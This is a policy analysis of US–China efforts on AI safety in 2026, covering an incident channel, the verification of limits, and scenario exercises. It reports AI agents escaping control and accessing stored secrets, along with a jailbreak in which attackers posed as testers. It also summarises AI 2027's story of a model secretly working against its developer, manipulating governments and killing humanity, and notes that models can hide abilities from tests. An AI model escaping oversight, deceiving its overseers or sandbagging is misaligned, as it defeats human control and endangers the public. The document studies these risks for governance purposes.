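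The two governments announced their new channel in almost the same words, which they did not do for the later understanding on military AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reported that China's State Council confirmed it the next day, using "AI" in place of "SI". Beijing has therefore committed in writing to a channel, alongside the wider AI dialogue.

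According to Berkowitz, Treasury Secretary Bessent worked on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The Straits Times reported that in November he described it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the AI dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel a proposal under development.

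The announcements did not settle which incidents would be serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh suggest covering sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify, although a government could easily have mistaken it for an attack. A better test for preventing misattribution would be whether an uncontrolled agent had entered a system in the other country. But this test would also include trivial cases, such as an agent filling in a visa form. The governments could handle those with a routine message and keep urgent alerts for break-ins.

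The two governments also have to decide who will staff the channel. Officials must be on duty at all hours, understand what an engineer is telling them, and have permission to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position. That permission may be the hardest requirement to meet in Beijing. On the American side, the Treasury has led the negotiations, but it does not test AI models or run emergency communications with foreign governments.

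The least settled question is what should happen after an alert. The recipient might have to reply within an hour, or might not have to reply at all. The sender might promise to shut down the agent, hand over a list of the computers it had reached, or allow questions from the other side's engineers. Either government might agree to delay retaliation for a day while the two compared evidence. A delay would do the most to prevent a mistaken counterattack, but it would be the hardest promise to make because a real attacker could use the extra day.

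### Two designs for an incident channel

Elmgren helped to write both IAPS proposals. They are better understood as a narrow and a broad version of one idea than as rivals.

| | July 2026 (Elmgren and Koh) | September 2026 (Godek and Elmgren) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic form | A simple, voluntary way to send alerts and share information | A standing dialogue with a coordinating group and several subgroups |
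| Hosts | Civilian agencies | Civilian and military subgroups |
| Scope | Technical facts about accidents, theft and misuse by non-state actors | Shared definitions, regular exchanges on risks and regulation, alert procedures, and reviews after incidents |
| Attribution | Excluded | Likely to come up in the reviews |

In the July design, the State Department might run the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The State Department already runs a nuclear risk reduction centre, which handles similar messages about nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration might run the Chinese end. Elmgren and Koh like the Cyberspace Administration because it understands the technology and is close to the top leadership, so it could pass an alert to engineers without waiting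 for it to go up the political chain.

They prefer civilian hosts because political disputes often interrupt military contacts. This is true of the Defense Telephone Link, but disputes can interrupt civilian talks too, as they did the climate talks in 2022. A civilian host probably makes a channel slightly more likely to stay open.

It also leaves a gap, because the Cyberspace Administration might be among the last to hear of a malfunction in one of the Chinese navy's autonomous weapons. The September design deals with this by giving military AI its own subgroup and adapting existing defence channels for incidents in the physical world. Another advantage is that China could suspend the military part during a quarrel and leave the civilian part running. But a larger structure takes longer to build and involves more meetings that either government could cancel.

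The most important difference is how they handle attribution. Elmgren and Koh want the July channel used to share facts, with arguments about blame left to others and clearly hostile acts by states handled elsewhere. An official could then report that an agent had escaped without admitting legal responsibility or listening to accusations.

But in the first hours, nobody knows whether an incident was a hostile act. If the port's engineers had to rule out an American attack before using the channel, they could not use it when they needed it most. The rule makes sense only as a limit on what officials discuss. They could report which systems an agent had reached, when it started and whether somebody had stopped it, and each government could then draw its own conclusions. Blame could wait for a review like the one in the September design, when investigators would have better evidence and both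 sides might be calmer.

Both designs depend on each government finding out about accidents at home. Elmgren and Koh accept that neither country has a mature system for this, but they would start on a channel anyway, because it will take time to negotiate and AI is advancing quickly. This seems reasonable, since even a badly informed official who answers the phone is better than none. But if domestic reporting is still poor when the channel opens, both sides should be warned that the other's silence may only mean its government doesn't know about an accident.

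### Deception, secrets and suspension

The most basic objection is that a government could attack and then claim that an agent had escaped. The accidents of 2026 make that excuse more plausible. The Chinese hackers who misused Claude in 2025 told it they were testing defences, so an attack may look like a test even in a company's own records. In the worked example, if Washington sent honest warnings in 60% of accidents and false ones in 60% of attacks, an analyst who received a warning would still put the chance of an attack at 70%.

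The best reply is to make warnings detailed enough to check. A government that tells its rival which computers an agent entered and how to remove the agent gives up any access it gained by breaking in, which an attacker who wants to keep spying will not do. If this reduced the share of attacks accompanied by a false warning from 20% to 5%, a warning would lower the suspicion of an attack from 70% to 16%. The method works less well for sabotage, where the attacker has already done the damage and loses little by claiming it was an accident.

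A related worry is that an alert would reveal secrets. While OpenAI's agents were loose, they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. Telling a foreign government about that at the time would have encouraged its spies to target those systems. A warning about a new model's escape could also reveal how capable the model was.

But the affected country mostly needs to know what has happened to its own systems, not how the agent got out of the developer's. The companies' public statements suggest that the two can be separated. Anthropic described what its agents had done while withholding the names of the victims and most of the transcripts, and OpenAI told the vendor about the software flaw its agents had used so that it could be fixed. Officials could send a short alert at once and share more after engineers had fixed the vulnerabilities.

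Some American officials may fear that China would ask for a reward for taking part, such as looser export controls. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither government can use the channel to extract concessions if both need it about equally. They see signs of such a shared need, since Mythos worried officials in both capitals and Xi has started to speak of loss of control. Their argument is convincing for setting up a channel that requires almost nothing of either side, but less convincing for keeping one open during a quarrel, when a government may value a show of anger more than a small reduction in risk.

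China's past behaviour makes that objection the hardest to answer. Elmgren and Koh propose regular non-emergency messages, formal recognition by both governments and a fixed procedure for renewal. Officials who exchange technical notes every week would at least know whether the line works, and Beijing would have to make a visible decision to stop. The channel has had one mild test so far, in November, when China threatened countermeasures over the American rule on rented chips, but its development does not appear to have stopped.

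If a government suspends the channel, it should say so openly. When both sides know the line is closed, the lack of a warning isn't evidence either way, so the analyst's suspicion stays at 70%. If the line is officially open but unused, the same silence can look like guilt and raise suspicion to 82%. China left the Defense Telephone Link in that state in 2022, dormant but never formally suspended. Better still, the two governments could agree, in the rules they have yet to draft, to keep the incident channel open whenever other talks stop.

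## Whether the two governments could agree on limits and check them

An incident channel would be useful once an AI system had escaped. Preventing the escape might require limits on what developers build. So far the two governments have mostly been working out how to talk about AI at all, and they have not publicly discussed any such limits.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but Geopolitechs notes that the talks produced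 no joint statement, project or rules.

Analysts disagree about what went wrong. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) argues that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the same mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead attributes the problem to generalists on both sides. The White House's list of participants partly supports the Asia Society's account, because China did send officials from its science, industry and internet agencies, though better-matched delegations would still have disagreed about chips.

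The talks lapsed when Trump took office, although Jake Sullivan had urged the new administration to continue them (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). They returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to set up guardrails with a competitor, but that he wanted some.

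Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed AI with Chinese officials again the weekend before the September summit in Washington. The analyst Paul Triolo had expected them to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). Days later the presidents approved the dialogue and the incident channel.

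| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to export controls and wanted the UN to lead on AI rules |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent described a protocol to keep models from non-state actors | The presidents agreed to start a dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November |
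| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

It is unclear whether the November session took place. When a reporter asked for a date in October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. A week later the talks were still pending (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Neither AsiaOne nor Xinhua mentioned a session in their reports on the presidents' meeting, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December.

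Officials may have met privately. Washington had promised only an "exchange", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), so it could also count the presidents' own conversation as one. That conversation would fit less well with the "next round" promised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggests that tariffs will dominate, because the two sides still have to settle their planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. They might also publish the action plan they promised in Shenzhen or set a date for the AI dialogue. They are very unlikely to agree on a limit on AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump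 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)), and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Do they fear the same thing?

An agreement on misaligned AI would require each government to believe that its own country's developers might lose control of a system. Xi has mentioned this danger, while Trump has called fears about AI a hoax.

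Technical experts in the two countries are closer to each other on AI risk than the countries' official documents are. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. According to the Asia Society, the AI safety framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 covers loss of control. The American executive order of June 2026 deals mainly with hacking. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before release, and officials use a classified test to decide which models qualify.

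Washington could hardly use a classified threshold in an agreement with Beijing. The Asia Society expects the two governments to address hacking and biological misuse first, and loss of control over AI only in the most optimistic case.

### What would the limit measure?

American developers have recently started to argue in public about limits on AI. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

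To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability the model gave to each actual next word. Suppose the probabilities for four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Multiplying them gives 1/1,024. The fourth root of 1,024 is about 5.7, which is the perplexity. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction.

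A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would give a treaty a convenient single number. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a developer could take a model just within the limit and spend months using reinforcement learning to train it to break into computer networks. The model would become far more dangerous, while its predictions of newspaper text might not improve at all. Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment.

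Any limit based on test scores could be gamed, because developers would want low scores and it is easy to make a model do worse. Normally they want high scores, which are hard to fake if the test is kept secret. An agreement between the United States and China would also need test passages in both English and Chinese, since a model trained mostly on Chinese would look less capable if tested in English.

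The alternative is to limit the compute used in training. Inspectors could check this without relying on the model's answers, but the limit would weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a fixed ceiling and still train a model that would need eight times that much compute today. A common ceiling would also restrict American companies first, because they have much more compute. Washington might therefore prefer a limit on abilities, which would address the danger more directly but be much harder to check.

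### Ways of checking

| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much compute a country could use | Smuggled and hidden chips |
| Monitoring data centres from outside | Large sites and roughly how much power they use | Cannot show what the chips are computing |
| Inspecting training runs | How much compute went into a model, and what kind of training it had | Exposes trade secrets and misses undeclared sites |
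| Testing finished models | Some dangerous abilities | A developer or a model can hide them |

To count chips, inspectors would start at the few factories that make advanced ones and follow each batch to its buyer. Chips already sold would be harder to count. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute smuggled to China range from the equivalent of 290,000 H100s to 1.6 million. The gap between those figures is over 50 times the number of chips OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, and those were an older type. Company records would narrow the range, but China would have to admit to having the smuggled chips. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

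Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment and power supply. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs something like 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images don't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread a training run over several smaller sites.

The governments could check limits on AI by inspecting how models are trained. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the whole training run, and inspectors would later check that the training described in those records could have produced the snapshots. Shavit designed the system so that developers could keep their models and data confidential.

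Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1% of a data centre's chips for a forbidden run, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used 10%, 29 would be enough. But no sample would reveal a data centre that inspectors didn't know about, so this method depends on the chip count. Inspectors would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips, which is difficult when one side's companies designed them.

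None of these methods can show that a model is misaligned. A developer might obey every limit and still produce a system with dangerous aims. The limits could only keep models below the level at which such aims would be catastrophic, or give researchers more time.

### A limit agreed between enemies

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers each country had. They signed it when relations were tense, less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked.

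Neither leader had to trust the other's figures, because each country could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite. Both countries promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them. But satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit the number of warheads. Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles for the rest of the decade.

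A limit on chips or training compute might fail in the same way. Inspectors could count the hardware while developers used better methods to train more capable models on it, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each launcher.

The 1972 US–Soviet agreement shows that rivals can accept limits when each can verify the other's compliance on its own. It was easier to reach in one respect, because each side was ahead in something. The Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads, whereas the United States now leads China in both AI models and compute. Governments also owned the missiles and had no commercial use for them, but a limit on AI would cost private companies money.

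### Who would carry it out?

The Asia Society argues that a shortage of suitable agencies may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with the authority to give orders.

On the American side, CAISI has the most testing experience, but developers take part voluntarily and it cannot block a release. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little background in AI. The NSA understands the technology, but including a spy agency in talks with China would be awkward.

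China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. Its closest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not itself test models. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. The foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the agencies that oversee AI companies. Mao Ning's answer in October suggests that another department may now be in charge of the dialogue.

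Some of these obstacles result from political choices. The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A president who wanted an agreement could reverse such decisions quickly, but training inspectors who understand frontier models would take longer. The Asia Society expects at least a year or two of work to produce a mix of technical exchanges and narrow promises rather than a single treaty.

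### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

The two countries could help each other make AI safer without agreeing on any limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of such joint work, which might advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

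Verification is a good candidate for joint research by the United States and China because a method for proving how much compute a training run used does little to make a model more capable. Each side would also trust the method more if its own engineers had helped design it and tried to cheat it. Joint work on the chips themselves would be more sensitive because it might expose details of Nvidia's designs.

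Testing is harder to divide into safe and unsafe parts. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would not let them share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Under this rule, an American team could explain how many testers it uses and when it stops a release, but it could not share the question that got a model to describe how to make a virus more infectious.

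Deciding whether to share methods for controlling models is difficult because these methods can also make the models more capable or useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. A better way to keep an AI agent obedient might likewise make a Chinese military agent more effective. Sharing it would still make sense to an American official who feared an uncontrolled Chinese system more than a reliable one. The United States told the Soviet Union about the devices that guard American nuclear weapons against unauthorised use for roughly the same reason.

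Nuclear misuse of AI may be an easier subject. Since April 2024 the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help spread nuclear weapons, and the agency and the company have built a filter for dangerous requests. China already has nuclear weapons, so it would gain little from learning how such a filter works, and neither government wants terrorists to build a bomb. The Asia Society considers hacking a more delicate subject because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and American concern about technology theft.

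### Trading chips for safety

Some people would offer China better chips in return for stronger safety commitments. Chinese officials have complained about chip controls since the Geneva talks, so Washington has something they seem to want. Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal.

The main difficulty is that Washington could easily deliver chips but would struggle to check China's safety promises. If China broke its promise after a year, Washington could stop further sales but could not recover the chips already in Chinese data centres, which Chinese companies would by then have used to train more powerful models. The offer may also be worth less than it seems, since China has bought few of the H200s already available to it. Beijing would probably want better chips, but Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on keeping the H200 as the most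 advanced chip China can buy.

Renting chips instead of selling them would reduce the risk, because access is easy to cut off. An American company could let a Chinese laboratory use advanced chips in a data centre outside China, on condition that inspectors could see how much compute each training run used. Chinese leaders might refuse because the arrangement would leave their best developers dependent on Washington. The inspections would also cover only the training done on the rented chips. Still, a small trial would test the inspection methods with less risk than a large sale.

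Paying for safety would also give Chinese officials a reason to withhold precautions they might otherwise have taken for their own protection, in the hope of being paid for them.

### Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists

In May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. Such a protocol is narrower than a limit on development, and the two countries' interests are closer on this issue because criminals attack banks and hospitals in both. Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao Qian works, would also start there, with hacking and biological misuse.

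Neither government has published the text of a protocol. A useful one might require developers to protect their models' weights from theft, check the identity of customers who ask for dangerous capabilities, and warn the other country about groups they have banned.

Open-weight models are the obvious problem, because such rules would do little to stop a criminal who could download a Chinese model four to seven months behind the best American one. Washington would therefore want China to restrict the release of its most capable open models. Such a restriction would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones and conflict with Beijing's promise to give poorer countries access to AI. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return, such as tighter controls on who can use closed American models.

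As a compromise, developers in both countries might test each new model for biological and hacking abilities and hold back the weights of any that exceeded an agreed level. American officials could check a Chinese company's results by downloading the model and repeating the tests. Chinese officials could not do the same with a closed American model unless its developer gave them access, and such access is one of the questions Brookings wants the dialogue to settle. The American check would also come only after a model's release, so if it showed that the model was dangerous, criminals could already have copies.

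## What scenario exercises and forecasts show

The United States and China have never tried to limit advanced AI together, so there is no record of how often such agreements succeed. Researchers instead write scenarios, run games with human players, or estimate probabilities.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A written scenario follows one possible future step by step. Because the writer has to decide who does what next, the exercise can expose a gap in a plan. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, so a scenario can't show that its future is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening.

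In scenario games, people play officials or executives and make their decisions. The games are good at revealing what players argue about and what they wish they had. But a few games are weak evidence of how often real leaders would make the same choice as the players. Even if only half of all possible groups would make that choice, four groups would all make it about 6% of the time.

Forecasts are easier to check than scenario exercises, but only in large numbers. A 20% forecast of war may have been sensible even if a war begins. Events that a good forecaster rates at 20% should happen about one time in five, but checking this takes dozens of events, and there will not be dozens of US–China AI races.

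### The race in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It was produced by the AI Futures Project, which was founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions have read it, including Vice President JD Vance.

The story concerns two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader decides to nationalise AI research and starts gathering chips and researchers at a protected site beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies think they could steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would then tighten its security. The spies' leaders must choose between stealing the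 current model and waiting for a better one.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that has tripled the speed at which the American company OpenBrain improves its algorithms. They use an insider's credentials to copy the model in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, but they do little damage because the Chinese site has cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

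The theft does not let China catch up, because DeepCent has less compute and so progresses at half OpenBrain's speed. By August 2027 China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

In the AI 2027 scenario, by September 2027 the newest system at the American company OpenBrain, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. At that speed, a two-month lead is equivalent to more than eight years of ordinary research, which helps explain why OpenBrain's managers are so afraid of losing their lead. But tests suggest that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The evidence is circumstantial, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using the system.

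### How the two endings depend on China

In one ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. China is three months behind by November 2027 and has also begun to fear misalignment, so it offers large concessions for a joint pause. The Americans refuse because they are winning. Meanwhile, Agent-4 has designed a successor to serve Agent-4's own aims. The American and Chinese systems each persuade their own government that the other country is building terrible weapons, and later negotiate a peace treaty. The treaty puts a new AI in charge, and that AI kills humanity in 2030.

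In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off, trains a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead as a result. The president makes up for this by forcing the other leading American developers to sell OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

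Diplomats then consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers think checks built into chips might work, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, so they agree on nothing. The president later decides to try to win outright. Eventually the two countries' superintelligent systems negotiate a treaty, in which the misaligned Chinese system betrays its government. The United States ends up dominating the world.

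Human diplomats fail in both endings, so neither tests what calmer relations would achieve. People who favour diplomacy can point to the Chinese offer that the Americans turned down. But the safer ending supports the case for an American lead at least as well, because OpenBrain recovers from its slowdown only by taking over its domestic competitors' compute. The scenario gives less support to MAIM, since both countries are still racing in early 2028 even though American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

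Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend either ending, although they think the committee was right to slow down in the second. They also say the second ending rests on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align the new systems.

### What has come true

The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It compared measures such as test scores, revenue and compute with the scenario, and found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of real time covers about eight months of the scenario. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

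| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| Other American companies are three to nine months behind the leader | Zero to two months, by the team's estimate in February 2026 |
| In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company is about six months behind | About four months on one index in August, which the team thinks may understate the gap |
| China has about 12% of AI compute | The team still considers this reasonable |
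| In mid-2026 the leading company's security can stop criminal gangs and insiders | The team doubts it, because Anthropic and OpenAI cannot yet secure themselves against AI agents |
| In mid-2026 Beijing begins to nationalise AI research | No sign of it |
| China steals a model's weights in February 2027 | Not yet due |

The technical predictions have held up better than the political one. Lifland and colleagues wrote "We aren't China experts" and accepted that Beijing did not seem to have "woken up" as their story required. They were roughly right about China's resources but wrong, at least so far, about how its government would use them, and the rest of the plot depends on that decision. Their error is consistent with the argument by Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet racing to superintelligence.

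The prediction could still come true late. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025, those it places in mid-2026 would happen around December 2026. But government decisions don't necessarily move at the same pace as test scores.

Some important events of 2026 have no counterpart in the scenario. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI about a year before the scenario's diplomats start to consider a treaty. OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and the heads of four leading American developers backed a coordinated slowdown. In the scenario, the companies trailing OpenBrain ask for regulation only in July 2027, once they can no longer compete. Real officials facing a vote like the committee's might therefore have more choices, though so far neither government has agreed to any slowdown.

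The dilemma also changes when other American companies are close behind the leader. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each one month behind. If OpenBrain stopped for six weeks in this scenario, it would lose its lead to another American company before DeepCent caught up, regardless of any agreement between Washington and Beijing.

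### Dates that moved in both directions

When the team published, it considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' median dates, by which they gave the event an even chance, were somewhat later. Many readers still took the title as a firm prediction. In July 2025 the team moved its model's median a year and a half later. After that, the forecast dates began to move earlier.

The table uses two milestones. An automated coder is an AI system so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

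| Date | Progress compared with the scenario | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of its pace | Automated coder in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | About 65% | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

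The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the November change. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November everyone on the team thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

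Estimates that move this quickly are a poor basis for a fixed timetable, even though forecasters should revise them when they get new evidence. The estimates also come from a small group that works closely together. In August Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, but he had guessed the inputs for all three. According to the same update, the team may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted its existing views.

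Larger surveys have a different weakness, which is that they can be out of date. Rendall and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. AI has advanced very quickly since then.

The team's forecasts provide little evidence about whether diplomacy could work. Since August, the team has assumed in every forecast that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so the forecasts estimate how long governments have if nobody intervenes. Under the November forecast, governments may have less time than the year or two the Asia Society thinks even modest US–China arrangements would take.

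### RAND's unidentified attacker

In spring 2025 Predd and colleagues began testing how American officials might handle an AI crisis. Their game, Robot Insurgency, is part of a series run by RAND, an American research organisation. The 50 players included seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts. They played in four groups, one made up entirely of officials and another with only one official.

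In each two-hour game, the players acted as the most senior members of the National Security Council, advising the president. In the first turn they learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

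| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, with China in it if possible |
| An AI system outside anyone's control | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

Players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help. The possibility of another attack also pushed them towards more aggressive action. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

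In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

The game's week of uncertainty was realistic, since OpenAI took about that long to notice its agents' escape in July 2026. The game supports the worry about misattribution, because experienced players considered opposite policies based on a guess. It does not show that they would have attacked China by mistake. Predd and colleagues describe the arguments without counting how many players blamed Beijing, and all the players were told the answer in the second turn.

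The most useful results are the lists of what players found missing. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI agent quickly and trace its owner, and noted that private companies employ most of the people who can do this. They also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and healthcare. All four groups thought stopping a runaway AI would require international cooperation, including with China. Players suggested setting up a back channel to Beijing beforehand, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger.

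The planned incident channel would meet that request if the two governments build it properly. One group warned that an AI system that had spread through the world's telecommunications could make ordinary phones and email unreliable. Washington and Beijing would then need a connection that did not depend on those networks.

RAND has since used the same format for other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games in which 119 people dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI.

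### Games with a Chinese team

Robot Insurgency had no Chinese team, so no player could respond to American offers or threats on China's behalf. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, separate teams play rival governments and companies. Each team decides which policies to adopt and which AI technologies to develop, and facilitators work out the consequences.

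In 2024 the designers described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between teams were destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

These patterns are facilitators' observations, so they do not give a reliable rate of cooperation or disaster. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because facilitators' judgements about what follows from each move affect how many games end badly. The game can still be informative because, unlike in a one-sided exercise, a team that wants an agreement has to persuade opponents who are free to reject or break it.

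### Why the results may mislead

Designers decide much of what happens in a scenario in advance. The RAND team deliberately emphasised loss of control, so in every game the attacker turned out to be an AI system. The exercise is therefore not evidence of how likely such an attack is. The six-to-four votes in *AI 2027* were also its writers' choice. They wrote the catastrophic ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for a path from the same starting point in which people stayed in control.

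Players know that nobody will die. They can also request backup systems for the whole economy in two hours without finding the money or defending the cost to Congress. Real officials might be more cautious than players about attacking China, or less cautious if 26 Americans had really been killed and voters were demanding a response.

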